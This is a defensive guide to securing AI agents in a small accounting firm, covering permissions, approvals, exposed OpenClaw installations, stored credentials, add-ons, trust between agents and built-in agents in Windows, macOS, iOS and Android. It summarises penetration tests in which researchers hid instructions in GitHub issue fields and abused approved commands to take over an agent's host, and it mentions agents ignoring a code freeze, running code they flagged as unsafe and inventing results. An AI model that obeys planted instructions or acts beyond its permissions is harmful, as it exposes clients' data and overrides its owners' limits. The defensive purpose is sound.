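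A reviewer can test whether an agent keeps access it should have lost by starting a long task on test data, withdrawing a permission halfway through, and seeing whether the next action that needs it fails. Suppose the accounting firm's agent last checked its permissions at eight in the morning, and at ten a client leaves and a manager removes the bookkeeper's access to that client's files. The agent can keep opening the files until it restarts, which may be that evening or next month. The firm needs a reference monitor that checks each request when the agent makes it. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete.

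### Modes that act without asking

Lemkin's freeze failed because it existed only as text in a conversation. He complained that Replit gave him no way to enforce it, and Masad promised a mode that would let the agent plan and discuss but not change anything.

Many agents act without asking for approval because their makers chose that default. OpenClaw runs commands on its owner's machine without asking, which its maintainers call "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). They assume each installation serves one trusted person, or a group whose members trust each other. That assumption doesn't fit a firm whose agent reads mail from strangers. In other products, users turn off approval requests because they find them disruptive.

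A setting that lets an agent act without approval may appear on the settings page under a name such as "full access" or "auto-approve". The log is more reliable, because a reviewer can count how many of last week's actions waited for a person's approval. If an agent sent 200 emails and none of them waited, nobody was checking them before they went out.

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company lets its coding agents work freely inside a sandbox but requires approval for actions outside it. A second agent can approve low-risk requests to reduce interruptions, and rules allow common harmless commands and can block dangerous ones. Administrators can prevent users from loosening these limits. The accounting firm could similarly let its agent read and file invoices freely but require approval for outgoing mail.

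Approval only works if the approver can see what they are approving. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests from 2025 in which IBM researchers attacked commercial agent products with permission. One product was an assistant that finds and repairs faults in GitHub projects. It starts work when a project's owner tags a reported problem. One or more agents locate the faulty code, others can write a repair, and the owner decides whether to accept it.

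Anyone allowed to report a problem could give the assistant instructions. The researchers hid theirs in parts of the report that the assistant read but GitHub did not display to the owner. An owner who tagged the problem could not see these instructions, though the developers had reasoned that tagging it meant consenting to everything the assistant then did. When the report contradicted the project's code, the assistant often relied on the report. An attacker could also practise on a project of their own first, because the assistant was open to the public and gave detailed feedback on failed attempts.

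The developers had also restricted the assistant to a list of approved commands. Some of these commands had little-known features that could start other programs, and the researchers used those features to take control of the assistant's host environment. From there they could reach stored copies of other projects. The monitoring did not raise an alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

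Eykholt and colleagues recommend treating any code an agent runs as untrusted. It should run in a sandbox under an account with few rights, and connect only to approved destinations. They also want software to decide whether to allow each use of a tool based on who is asking, which project the request concerns and how sensitive the data is. A list of approved commands can't take these factors into account.

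### Control interfaces reachable from the internet

An agent's control interface is the page or network connection through which its owner gives it orders and changes its settings. An attacker who gets into it can give the agent orders directly, without planting instructions in an email. On an ordinary installation, OpenClaw's interface accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, one exception is its container images (ready-made packages for running the software), which accept outside connections by default. Some owners also open the interface to the internet themselves.

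Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that it found 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, 2026. In February, another security company, SecurityScorecard, published a count of 40,214 installations at 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard blamed badly configured access controls and known flaws. longform.social cites higher, later counts of 135,000 from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 from Censys on March 31, the latter nearly triple Censys's January count. It explains that the two companies measured different things at different times.

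These figures are less precise than they look. Censys searched for the title of OpenClaw's control page, which shows that the page is visible but not that a stranger can log in. SecurityScorecard called 63% of the installations it observed vulnerable but linked only 1,493 of the 40,214, under 4%, to known vulnerabilities. It must have used a broader definition of "vulnerable" for the larger figure. It also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, which may have had nothing to do with the agent. Still, the counts show that tens of thousands of owners let anyone on the internet reach a page meant for one person.

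An exposed installation is more dangerous when the software has many flaws. OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities between November 2025 and May 2026, or about four a week. Five were critical and another 41 were high-severity. OpenClaw's popularity attracts people who look for flaws, so a shorter list for another agent doesn't prove that the other agent is safer. But an OpenClaw owner who fell a month behind on updates in that period could have been missing more than a dozen fixes.

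Other products have had similar problems. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that two deployment modes of the agent product Paperclip let outsiders run commands without logging in. Running a service only on the owner's computer does not always protect it. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents* (Waqas, 2026) describes a network setting in NemoClaw, which is meant to make OpenClaw safer, that let malicious websites reach the program running the model on the user's own machine. A website could then plant lasting instructions in the agent.

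A reviewer can check for exposure by trying to open the agent's control page from a phone that isn't on the office network. If the page opens, the owner can fix this by restricting the interface to the local machine, requiring a long random password, and reaching it from elsewhere only through an encrypted private connection. OpenClaw also has a command that audits its settings. Its maintainers advise owners to deal first with any agent that strangers can message and that has tools switched on, and then with exposure to the public internet. Next are remote control of the browser, file permissions and add-ons, and last is the choice of model.

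A clean audit doesn't show that the settings are right. Eykholt and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's rules apply at several levels with complicated precedence, so an owner can write a valid rule that doesn't do what they intended. An automated audit can't detect that. Pirch and colleagues found that OpenClaw's audit checks for one form of a dangerous programming pattern and misses all the others.

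### Secrets stored where the agent can read them

An agent needs passwords or access keys to use other services, and the easiest place to put them is a settings file it can open. OpenClaw's documentation lists several files that can hold credentials. OpenClaw also saves conversations to disk, so any program with access to the owner's files may be able to read a password that someone once typed into a chat.

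OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, added a protected store for credentials. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), the store isn't encrypted on disk, and a new sandbox for untrusted code is off by default. Encryption would help if someone stole the computer, but it wouldn't stop an agent that can request the decrypted key.

IBM's other penetration test examined a platform on which customers build chat agents from ready-made tools, two of which could run any Python program. The platform had few restrictions because its designers expected customers to add safeguards before putting their agents into real use. When the researchers asked for a program that would let them control the machine remotely, the model identified the code as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The platform also had a debugging page that let them run code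 without involving the model.

Once inside, the researchers found security certificates, the addresses of internal services and data left over from earlier sessions, which could have exposed one customer's material to another. Nothing limited outgoing connections. They recommend removing anything the task doesn't need from the environment, allowing connections only to approved destinations, and logging the agent's steps as well as their effects. They reported the flaws in both products to those responsible, but their paper does not record which fixes the developers adopted.

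A reviewer can look for the same problem by logging in as the agent and searching its settings, logs and memory for passwords and keys. OpenAI keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's keyring, a protected store for passwords. NemoClaw keeps credentials where the agent cannot read them directly. In Pirch and colleagues' tests, an attack that collected credentials worked on OpenClaw and failed on the other three agents. Moving a key out of the agent's reach prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the key by calling the tool that holds it. Limiting that misuse requires narrower permissions.

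### Unvetted add-ons

People can add a skill or tool in seconds, often without anyone else in the organisation knowing, and hundreds of malicious skills have already appeared for OpenClaw. The six agencies warn about tools published under the same names as legitimate ones, or similar names. They also note that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, so a maker can increase a tool's use just by rewording its description.

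An add-on can pass a check at installation and still do harm later. In OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, a skill written by Pirch and colleagues could download and run new code after installation. It could also read another skill's private log and write to the agent's memory. OpenClaw can load changes to a skill during a session, so anyone who can edit the skill's folder can influence what the agent does next.

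An add-on is a warning sign if nobody can say who approved it, which version they approved and what job it is needed for. The agencies recommend that the organisation keep a list of approved tools and versions and check it regularly. The owner should block anything not on the list, remove add-ons that aren't needed for any job, and stop the agent from changing its own skill folders.

### Agents that trust one another by default

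Organisations that add a second agent often let it act on whatever the first one sends, because both belong to them. If the accounting firm bought a payments agent and let it accept every request from the invoice agent, a false account number in an email could pass through both. In the agencies' procurement scenario, other agents likewise come to rely on one agent with far too much access.

Agents that trust each other can also spread errors without an attacker. The agencies describe planning, retrieval and execution agents that keep handing each other unclear tasks until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. While this is happening, one agent selects a malicious or misconfigured tool, and the tool's instructions spread to the other agents.

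A reviewer can find this setting by having one agent send another a request that the sender isn't allowed to make. The receiving agent's software should refuse the request, even though it comes from inside the system. The setting can be corrected by giving each agent its own permissions, making it prove its identity to the others, and checking requests again wherever one agent hands work to another. OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate installations and credentials for groups that don't trust each other. By default, OpenClaw agents that can send messages are allowed to send them across conversations and messaging services, but owners can restrict this.

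The agencies also suggest requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes. If the agents all use the same model, though, one misleading document may deceive them all.

### Can organisations keep to low-risk tasks?

The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they open their guidance by noting that agents increasingly support mission-critical work in critical infrastructure and defence. They also include many pages on controls for high-impact actions, such as human approval before an agent deletes critical records. Much of this would be unnecessary if the agencies expected everyone to keep to low-risk tasks.

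The agencies are cautious because existing tests of agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real working conditions. Until tests and standards improve, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to value reversibility and containment above efficiency. They add that an organisation should consider dropping a low-value process altogether, which may be safer than giving it to an agent.

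OpenAI has gone well beyond this advice. Its agents work on the company's own software, with the sandboxes, network limits and logs it describes for Codex. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* reports that the company also runs agents of the OpenClaw type, and lists separate agent identities among its controls. This shows that a company with many security engineers considers running such agents manageable. It is weak evidence that others can manage it, because OpenAI sells Codex and its account of using Codex gives no figures on how often the controls failed. Unlike a firm of 25 accountants, OpenAI also has a security team to investigate alerts.

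To follow the agencies' advice, the accounting firm would have to give up its invoice agent, because nearly all its files contain confidential client data and better settings would not make them less sensitive. It could still use an agent for work such as collecting published tax deadlines. A firm that wants more than this should acknowledge that it is going beyond the advice and name the person who accepts the risk. It can still heed the agencies' warning against broad or unrestricted access and follow their recommendation to start with limited access and autonomy and extend them gradually, beginning with jobs whose mistakes it can reverse.

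### The accounting firm's three worst settings

Suppose the firm now does the review. The agent's control page opens only on one office computer, and the firm has no other agents for this one to trust. The agent's only add-on is an invoice skill that an employee has read and locked to one version. The software checks permissions only when it starts each morning. This needs correcting, but three other settings are more dangerous.

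1. The agent uses the bookkeeper's account, which can open all 12,000 files. The firm should limit each job to the 40 files of the client concerned.
2. The agent sends email to any address and posts ledger entries without asking. A planted instruction could send out a payroll file or change a supplier's account number before anyone noticed. The firm should have the agent save its emails as drafts, and hold any change to bank details until the bookkeeper confirms it with the supplier by phone.
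3. The bookkeeper's password is in a settings file that the agent can read. Anyone who obtained it could log in directly and avoid every limit on the agent. The firm should change the password and keep the agent's new credentials where the model and its tools cannot read them.

The firm should turn off automatic sending first, because that takes a few minutes and blocks the easiest way for the files to leak. It should change the password on the same day. Restricting file access will take longer, because something other than the model has to determine which client a job is for before the agent opens any files.

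## Deciding whether to switch on an agent built into the operating system

The accounting firm chose its invoice agent, but its computers and phones may come with agents built in. An operating-system agent is one that the maker of Windows, macOS, iOS or Android supplies with the system. Windows has Copilot Actions, an experimental agent that clicks, types and scrolls through programs as a person would. Apple's iPhones have Siri AI, a rebuilt Siri assistant that arrived with iOS 27 in September 2026. The firm doesn't have to buy either, so it decides whether to switch them on or leave them on.

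### Five ways the attack surface could grow

Phones and, to a lesser extent, computers keep applications apart. A photo app can't open the mail app's messages just because both are on the same phone. An operating-system agent is useful largely because it works across applications. *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* (Sullivan, 2026) describes a demonstration at Apple's developer conference in June 2026, where a presenter asked Siri to plan a party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the schedule from the internet, searched the user's messages for a mention of coconut cookies, drafted an invitation with the recipe and prepared to send it to a group chat.

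That one errand involved private data, outside content and a way to send messages. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", because an outsider who plants text in the content may be able to make the agent send out the private data. An organisation that sets up its own agent can leave out one of the three. For example, it can block an agent that reads strangers' mail from opening client files. An assistant for the whole device has all three unless its maker or owner removes one.

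The agent also takes input from more sources. Apple's *Secure your app*, a talk for developers at the same conference, advised treating anything from an outside party as part of the attack surface, including calendar invitations, which anyone can send. Microsoft (2025) warns on its support page for Windows agents that malicious content in a document, or in the text and buttons of a program's window, can override an agent's instructions. The agent might then send out data or install malware. In an office, the Downloads folder is an obvious place for such a document, because browsers save files from strangers there.

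An operating-system agent may or may not hold its user's full authority, depending on its design. Copilot Actions runs under a separate Windows account with fewer rights. But Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* also describes a coding agent that runs in the user's own session, with optional filters on the files and networks it can reach. Without those filters, such an agent could open whatever the user can. A separate account narrows that access, but a planted instruction can still do just as much damage in the folders the agent is allowed to change.

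These agents also arrive by update, including in organisations that have never decided to use one. Klosowski (2026), in *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access*, explains that enabling Siri AI merges it with Spotlight, the iPhone's search function, so someone who pulls down on the screen to look for a contact is also using Siri. A large company's security staff would probably examine such a change before employees got it, but the 25 accountants are more likely to discover it on their own phones. Vendors can avoid much of this problem by leaving an agent off until someone chooses to turn it on, as Microsoft does with Copilot Actions.

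Finally, one flaw can affect a very large number of machines. Fox News reports that RSAC Research, a security research group, manipulated the model that runs on Apple devices in 76 of 100 tests. The researchers told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. According to AppleInsider, nobody had found evidence that criminals were using the method.

A single supplier can fix a flaw for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, whereas people running OpenClaw had to install each fix themselves. A flaw shared by all users is therefore most dangerous when an attacker finds it before the vendor does, or when an office delays its updates.

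The concerns about working across applications and reading outside content are the hardest to address, because an agent that did neither would be of little use. Microsoft and Apple can do more about the concerns over authority, updates and shared flaws, and in some cases they already have.

### What a built-in agent might do better

Defenders of these agents can reply that the operating system can enforce limits that an application can't. If an application's maker promises that its agent will stay out of the payroll folder, the user has to trust that it will. But the operating system controls whether files in that folder can be opened, regardless of the model's output.

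According to Apple's engineers, app makers offer Siri particular actions, such as deleting a photo, and each action has a fixed risk rating based on its side effects. When the model picks an action, software outside the model combines the rating with the current state of the device to determine the risk. If the risk is high, the action runs only if the user confirms it. Apple says in the developer forum thread *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* that an app maker can also require someone to unlock the device first.

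This is a reference monitor, but the software can't establish that a user who tapped "confirm" understood what would happen. Apple's engineers also told developers that the risk of indirect prompt injection can be reduced but not yet removed.

The enforcement argument is also not enough reason for an office to use the operating system maker's own agent, because Windows can now place the same kind of limits on agents from other companies. It is still a good reason to want controls in the operating system.

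Defenders can also argue that a built-in agent keeps people from installing a worse one. An employee who wants help with a tedious job may install an agent on their own, perhaps OpenClaw, which did worst in Pirch and colleagues' tests. A recent dispute on the Mac illustrates the risk. In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) recounts the journalist Jason Aten's claim that Muse, an agent made by Meta, read and uploaded his private messages after he declined to connect them. The facts are unclear, as Heer found Aten's account confusing, and the developer Jeff Johnson concluded that Aten must at some point have given Muse access to the whole disk.

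Switching on a built-in agent to replace Muse or OpenClaw helps only if employees stop using the outside agent. If an employee keeps both, the firm has two agents to manage instead of one. The firm could also ban outside agents and leave the built-in one off, but staff are more likely to ignore a ban when they have no approved alternative.

### Signal's objection

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, has criticised these agents since before most of them were on sale. At the South by Southwest conference in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, books tickets, adds the date to the user's calendar and messages their friends. It would need access to the browser, a credit card, the calendar and the messaging app, with almost unlimited control of the device.

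Signal encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them. An agent on one person's phone reads them after decryption and may send them to a company's servers for processing. Whittaker argues that Signal's protection depends on the separation between applications and the operating system, that the agent breaks down this separation, and that an app maker can't rebuild it alone.

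Signal had already faced a version of this problem with Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves pictures of the screen so that the user can search them later. In May 2025 Signal began blocking screenshots of its Windows app by default, with a technique normally used for copyrighted video, because Microsoft had given app makers no better way to keep their apps' contents out of Recall. The block can interfere with screen readers, which blind people use. Recall is not an agent, but it raises the same question of consent, because the other people in a conversation never agreed to have it recorded.

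Microsoft had by then made Recall optional, encrypted the saved pictures and required users to prove their identity before viewing them. Its design for Copilot Actions addresses another of Whittaker's criticisms. The agent runs under a separate account that can use only a few of the user's folders and the programs available to everyone on the PC. It should therefore be unable to access a messaging app that is installed for just one user and stores its messages outside those folders.

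Siri can call only the actions that an app's developer has offered to it. For requests too complex for the phone, Apple promises to use servers that keep no user data and that outside researchers can inspect. Sullivan cautions that Siri's largest model derives from Google's Gemini and may run partly in Google's data centres, and that users have to take Apple's word that this arrangement is secure until researchers can inspect it too.

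These measures reduce what an agent can reach without permission. They do much less to protect material that a user has allowed it to read, and Whittaker's objection still holds there. The objection also applies to the accounting firm. The bakery trusts the firm with the bank statements it emails, and an employee who lets an agent read them is making a decision on the bakery's behalf.

### Windows settings, one at a time

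Copilot Actions depends on a Windows setting named "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, but it then applies to everyone who uses that PC, including people without administrator rights. In a small firm, the administrator may be the person who first set up the computer. If that person turns the setting on to try the agent and forgets to turn it off, it stays on for any colleague who shares the PC.

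The setting lets Windows create an account for the agent and an agent workspace, a second desktop session where the agent works while the user keeps using the first. The agent sees little of the user's desktop. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promises to defend the workspace as a recognised security boundary, so it should treat any way out of the workspace as a flaw to repair. Microsoft also requires agents that integrate with Windows to have a trusted digital signature, so that it can block any that turn out to be harmful. The signature establishes who made the agent but is not evidence that the agent resists planted instructions.

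#### The six folders

Most of the firm's exposure would come from six folders in each user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. The first preview fell short of the principle Microsoft stated in October 2025, that an agent gets access only to what the user explicitly permits. Once the setting was on, Windows gave an agent read and write access to all six folders whenever it needed them, and the only way to prevent this was to turn off the whole setting.

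Microsoft corrected this in December 2025. In preview versions of Windows from build 26100.7344 onwards, Windows asks the user before an agent opens the folders. Each agent has its own settings page with three options: always allow access, ask every time, or never allow it. This is an improvement because a user can refuse one agent without refusing them all.

But the user still has to allow or refuse access to all six folders together. A user who wants an agent to sort holiday photographs in Pictures also has to let it into Documents. The permission covers writing as well as reading, so an agent that follows a planted instruction could alter or overwrite files. A user who is asked the same question several times a day may well choose "always allow" to stop being asked.

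These options don't control all of an agent's access. Agent accounts can open any folder open to every signed-in user of the PC, such as the public profile. Many offices have such a folder for the scanner, and it fills up with signed letters and copies of passports. The firm would have to look for these folders before switching the agent on. An agent can also use any program installed for all users, unless an administrator reinstalls it for particular people only.

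#### Connectors and approvals

Agent connectors link an agent to Windows programs and system tools through MCP. A connector can give an agent access to much more than the folders. For example, refusing access to Documents doesn't stop an agent from reading the same document through a mail connector. Windows keeps a register of the connectors on each PC. Since December 2025, registered connectors have run inside the agent workspace by default, Windows has asked permission before an agent uses them, and the agent's settings page has shown which ones are on. Running a connector in the workspace limits what its program can do to the PC, but it doesn't protect an email account that the connector has legitimate access to.

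Microsoft has been less definite about approvals for individual actions. Its stated goals include having users approve every request for their data and every action an agent takes, but its October 2025 description of Copilot Actions said only that the agent "may request additional user approval" for sensitive steps. The user can watch the agent work and take over at any time, but a background agent appeals mainly to people who don't want to watch it. A firm should test which actions make the agent ask for approval, using invented files and an email account with no real contacts.

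### What Microsoft released in 2026

The most important change is Microsoft Execution Containers, or MXC, which became generally available on Windows 11 in October 2026. A developer or administrator lists the files and network addresses that an agent needs, and the agent can't change this list. MXC then runs the agent, or the parts of it that the developer chooses, in a sandbox that allows access only to what is on the list.

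Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's files and read the live server's settings, but may not change those settings. The model might conclude that editing them is the fastest way to finish the job, but any attempt to do so should fail, whatever caused it.

The early version that Microsoft announced in June offered two kinds of container. One restricts a single process within the user's environment and suits short pieces of code a model has just written. The other gives the agent its own session, with a separate account, desktop and clipboard, although the first release supported only sessions without an interactive desktop. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's main components could already run in these containers on Windows, and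 that GitHub's command-line coding agent used them for the code it generates.

MXC protects a user only if the agent's maker or an administrator has set it up, so Windows does not confine every agent even though MXC is generally available. The protection also depends on the list of what the agent may access. If a developer lists the whole Documents folder, the agent may read everything in it. A buyer should therefore ask who can see and change the list, and which parts of the agent run in MXC.

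For an ordinary office, the tools for managing these containers matter as much as the containers themselves, but the tools were less advanced. In October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft planned "soon" to let administrators control the containers through Intune, its service for managing company devices. Microsoft also said it would "soon" add features to distinguish an agent's activity from a person's and to bring local agents under Agent 365, its product for monitoring agents.

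Microsoft's antivirus program, Defender, offers some protection against prompt injection to all Windows customers, including home users. Microsoft's announcement includes no figures on how many attacks Defender stops, so a buyer should treat it as an extra layer of protection.

The new Copilot desktop app is a separate product from Copilot Actions, though the two are easy to confuse. Microsoft announced the app in September 2026 in *Microsoft Introducing new Unified Copilot Desktop App with Home, Code, and Autopilot*. Home combines ordinary chat with Cowork, which can take on a whole job for the user. One of Microsoft's examples is preparing a financial close package, the documents that accountants produce at the end of a period. Code lets people without programming experience build small programs. Autopilot is a personal agent that keeps working when its user isn't there.

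| Feature | Status in Microsoft's announcements and related reports |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts, agent workspace and Copilot Actions | In preview for testers in December 2025; the setting was still "experimental" and off by default in October 2026 |
| Separate folder permission for each agent | In preview versions of Windows since December 2025 |
| Microsoft Execution Containers | Generally available since October 2026, for agents set up to use them |
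| Control of the containers through Intune | Promised "soon" in October 2026 |
| Home and Code in the new Copilot app | Due to reach an early-access programme within weeks of the September 2026 announcement |
| Autopilot | Due to enter a wider private preview at the end of September 2026 |
| Copilot acting on the PC with the help of local files | Announced in October 2026 as something Copilot "will be able to" do |

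The last row comes from *Microsoft Building Windows 11 for hybrid intelligence*, which Microsoft issued on the same day as the MXC announcement. It also says that Copilot will act only with the user's permission. The evidence for the October status of the Windows setting is *AI apps want the keys to your computer* (Komando, 2026), a consumer advice piece in which Komando tells readers where to find the setting and to turn it off if they aren't using it.

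An office that leaves "Experimental agentic features" off has therefore decided only about Copilot Actions. It shouldn't assume the same switch controls Cowork or Autopilot, which handle email, documents and meetings through a Microsoft 365 account. An agent from another company that runs in the user's own session can run with the switch off.

### How Apple's approach differs

A Mac app normally needs permission before it opens the Desktop, Documents or Downloads folder, a network drive or a removable disk. For developers outside Apple who make agents, Full Disk Access has long been a convenient way to avoid most of these checks. Apple created it for programs such as backup software, which have to copy everything, but any app can ask for it.

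On October 2, 2026, Apple warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history without those people fully understanding it (Bell, 2026, *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'*). Apple said the danger would grow as agents became more capable, and that this access could also harm the people a user communicates with. Whittaker had made much the same argument about messaging apps. Apple promised new controls but did not describe them.

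The controls appeared in mid-November in a test version, macOS 27.3 beta 2. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes them step by step. When a user adds an app to the Full Disk Access list, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the protected folders the user picks. To give the app full access, the user has to click a button labelled "Bypass System Protections", approve each type of data separately, and enter a password. A warning sign then stays beside the app in the settings.

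*Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple also split the permission that lets one app control others in two. One is for assistive technology, such as software for people who can't use a mouse, and the other is for overriding the protections of the system and other apps. Users can make an app ask each time, and an indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another. Some testers have already complained that they can't dismiss the indicator, which will probably make people notice it less over time.

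These controls are finer than the ones in Windows, where a single choice covers six folders, but they also have gaps. Tsai, who develops Mac software, points out that an app still can't tell the system which folders it needs, so the user has to work this out from the maker's instructions. There is no read-only option either, so an agent that only has to read last year's accounts can also change them. Tsai adds that customers regularly report faults in the Mac's permission system, including apps that never show up in the list. Another developer doubted that users would understand the combinations they were choosing, while the technology writer John Gruber thought the new design gave people more control than the old one.

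The most important gap for an office is that the new questions appear only for new requests, so permissions that users granted earlier remain in force. If a bookkeeper gave an agent Full Disk Access in the summer, the update won't trigger a question about it, and someone has to open the permissions list and remove the agent by hand.

Offices that manage their Macs centrally also need to check how they grant control of the Mac. According to an Apple engineer in the forum thread *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, macOS 27 no longer lets administrators do this through the older type of management profile, so they have to use a newer method.

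In macOS 27, Siri has access to an app unless the user excludes it, whereas an agent from another company has to ask for access. Heer worries that tighter rules for other companies' agents will entrench this advantage, although he doubts that protecting Siri is Apple's motive. The security case for treating Siri differently is that Apple controls both the assistant and the checks on it, and that customers already trust Apple with the rest of the system. However, instructions planted in an email can still reach Siri.

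Apple is also still expanding what Siri can control. AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026) reported in November that wider control of Apple's own apps was some months away. A firm that judges Siri acceptable today will need to reassess it when that update arrives.

### Android

On Android, Google's assistant Gemini can use apps in several ways. Since Android 16, an app can offer particular functions to an assistant, much as apps on Apple's systems do for Siri. Only software with a special permission may call these functions. Early in 2026, Google also began testing a version of Gemini that operates a few shopping, food-delivery and ride-hailing apps through their screens, in a window where the user can watch and stop it. This approach resembles Copilot Actions more than Siri, because the app's maker doesn't have to prepare each action in advance.

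An update can also change which apps an assistant can use. In July 2025, Google allowed Gemini to help with calls, text messages and WhatsApp even for people who had turned off the record of their Gemini activity. Many users had assumed that turning off the record also limited what Gemini could do. To keep Gemini out of those apps, they had to find a different setting and disconnect each app.

The accounting firm's main question about either kind of phone is whether it receives clients' mail. If it does, the firm can have staff exclude the mail app from Siri or disconnect it from Gemini. On Android, the firm can also use a work profile, which separates an employer's apps and data from personal ones.

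### The accounting firm's choices

The simplest choice is to leave the Windows agent off on all 25 PCs. Staff lose very little, since Copilot Actions is still experimental and the firm has run without it until now. The firm should give employees everyday accounts without administrator rights, so that nobody can turn the setting on without an administrator. It should also check the installed programs for other companies' agents, which the setting does not affect, and review the Full Disk Access list on any Macs.

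If some staff want to try the agent, the firm has to choose PCs as well as people, because the switch on each PC applies to everyone who uses it. Switching it on for two PCs instead of 25 means fewer places where something can go wrong, but just as much data could be lost from each. If a bookkeeper keeps 40 working copies for each of 30 clients in Documents, permission for the six folders exposes 1,200 files. The same permission covers Downloads, where the bookkeeper's browser saves attachments from strangers. The two PCs should therefore belong to people who don't keep client files on them, and nobody else should use them.

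The firm could also switch the agent on with tighter limits. It would choose "never allow" for the six folders and share one extra folder with the agent's account, as it would with a colleague. That folder would hold only what the job needs. The firm would leave off every connector the job doesn't require, and would avoid any that can send email. It would then sign in to an ordinary account on the PC and note which shared folders and programs are open to everybody, since the agent could use these too.

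With these limits, the agent could collect published tax deadlines and put them in a calendar for the staff to check. A planted instruction on a web page might still lead to a wrong date, but the agent would have no client files to send. This task would also fit the six agencies' advice.

The best course for now is to leave the setting off on all PCs except, at most, one spare with these limits. The firm loses little by waiting, and Microsoft has not yet delivered the central controls that would let an administrator see and restrict agents on all 25 machines. If the firm later extends the trial to client work, it should start with one client's folder, with that client's agreement.

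Someone also has to be responsible for the decision after it is made. Komando advises checking these lists every month, because updates add permissions. In a firm without security staff, the office manager could do this and keep a one-page record of which PCs have the agent on, which folders and connectors it can use, and the date of the last check.

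## Giving the agent an identity of its own

Copilot Actions works under a Windows account created for it, whereas the accounting firm's invoice agent still logs in as a bookkeeper. Changing the bookkeeper's password and hiding it from the model makes the password harder to steal, but everything the agent does in that account still appears under the bookkeeper's name.

The alternative is an agent identity, which is an account or credential that belongs to the agent and marks its actions as its own. It works best with delegation, in which a user grants an agent limited authority to act on the user's behalf.

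### Three ways to log an agent in

Lending an agent a person's login is quick, and people do it with both personal and work accounts, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity. The agent can then open whatever the person can. If a bookkeeper shares a login with an agent and a false entry turns up in the ledger, the bookkeeper can't show that the agent made it, and a dishonest bookkeeper could blame the agent for their own entry. A shared login doesn't provide what security specialists call non-repudiation, which is proof of who did something that is strong enough to stop them from denying it later. An agent that runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account causes the same problem, even if nobody gave it a password.

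Another common arrangement is a service account, which belongs to software. Several programs often share one. Suppose the firm's agent shares an account with the backup program and the payroll export. The account needs enough access for all three, and the log doesn't show which of them opened a file or which employee wanted it opened. If the account's key leaks, replacing it stops all three programs until somebody updates each one, so the firm has a reason to delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that organisations share among agents, protect badly or never change.

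| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the log shows | How the firm stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's login | Everything that person can | The person | Change the password, which also interrupts the person |
| Shared service account | Everything any of the programs needs | The account | Replace the key, which also interrupts the other programs |
| Own identity with delegated authority | What the user has delegated, within the user's own rights | The agent and the user it acted for | Withdraw the grant or disable the agent's account |

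The last row holds only if someone has limited the agent's access. If an "invoice agent" account had access to all 12,000 files, the firm could trace actions to the agent and stop it easily, but a successful attack would expose as much as before.

### A trusted agent that approves the wrong payment

In a scenario from the six agencies' guidance, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. Because all of this happens under the agent's trusted identity, the logs look legitimate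 and the organisation is slow to notice.

With a borrowed login, these logs would point to an innocent person, perhaps the head of purchasing, and the investigation would probably start there. With a shared account, several programs would be under suspicion. If the agent has its own identity, the logs correctly show that the procurement agent approved the payments. This shortens the investigation once somebody has noticed a problem, but it does little to help anyone notice it, because the agent approves payments every day.

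Delegation attaches an employee's name to each action, alongside the agent's own. If every approval must carry a particular employee's authority, the payment system can refuse any that lacks it or that carries the authority of someone who isn't allowed to approve payments. This would have blocked some of the attacker's requests, but an attacker who waited for a genuine purchase and then altered the amount would still succeed.

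The agencies recommend that developers give each agent its own cryptographic keys or certificates and that organisations keep a register of approved agents. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. These measures work well against an outsider's program that pretends to be the procurement agent, but they wouldn't have helped much in the scenario, where the attacker used the real one. A more relevant recommendation from the agencies is that agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and should need approval to pass on authority unless the grant has an expiry time and a record of who gave what to whom.

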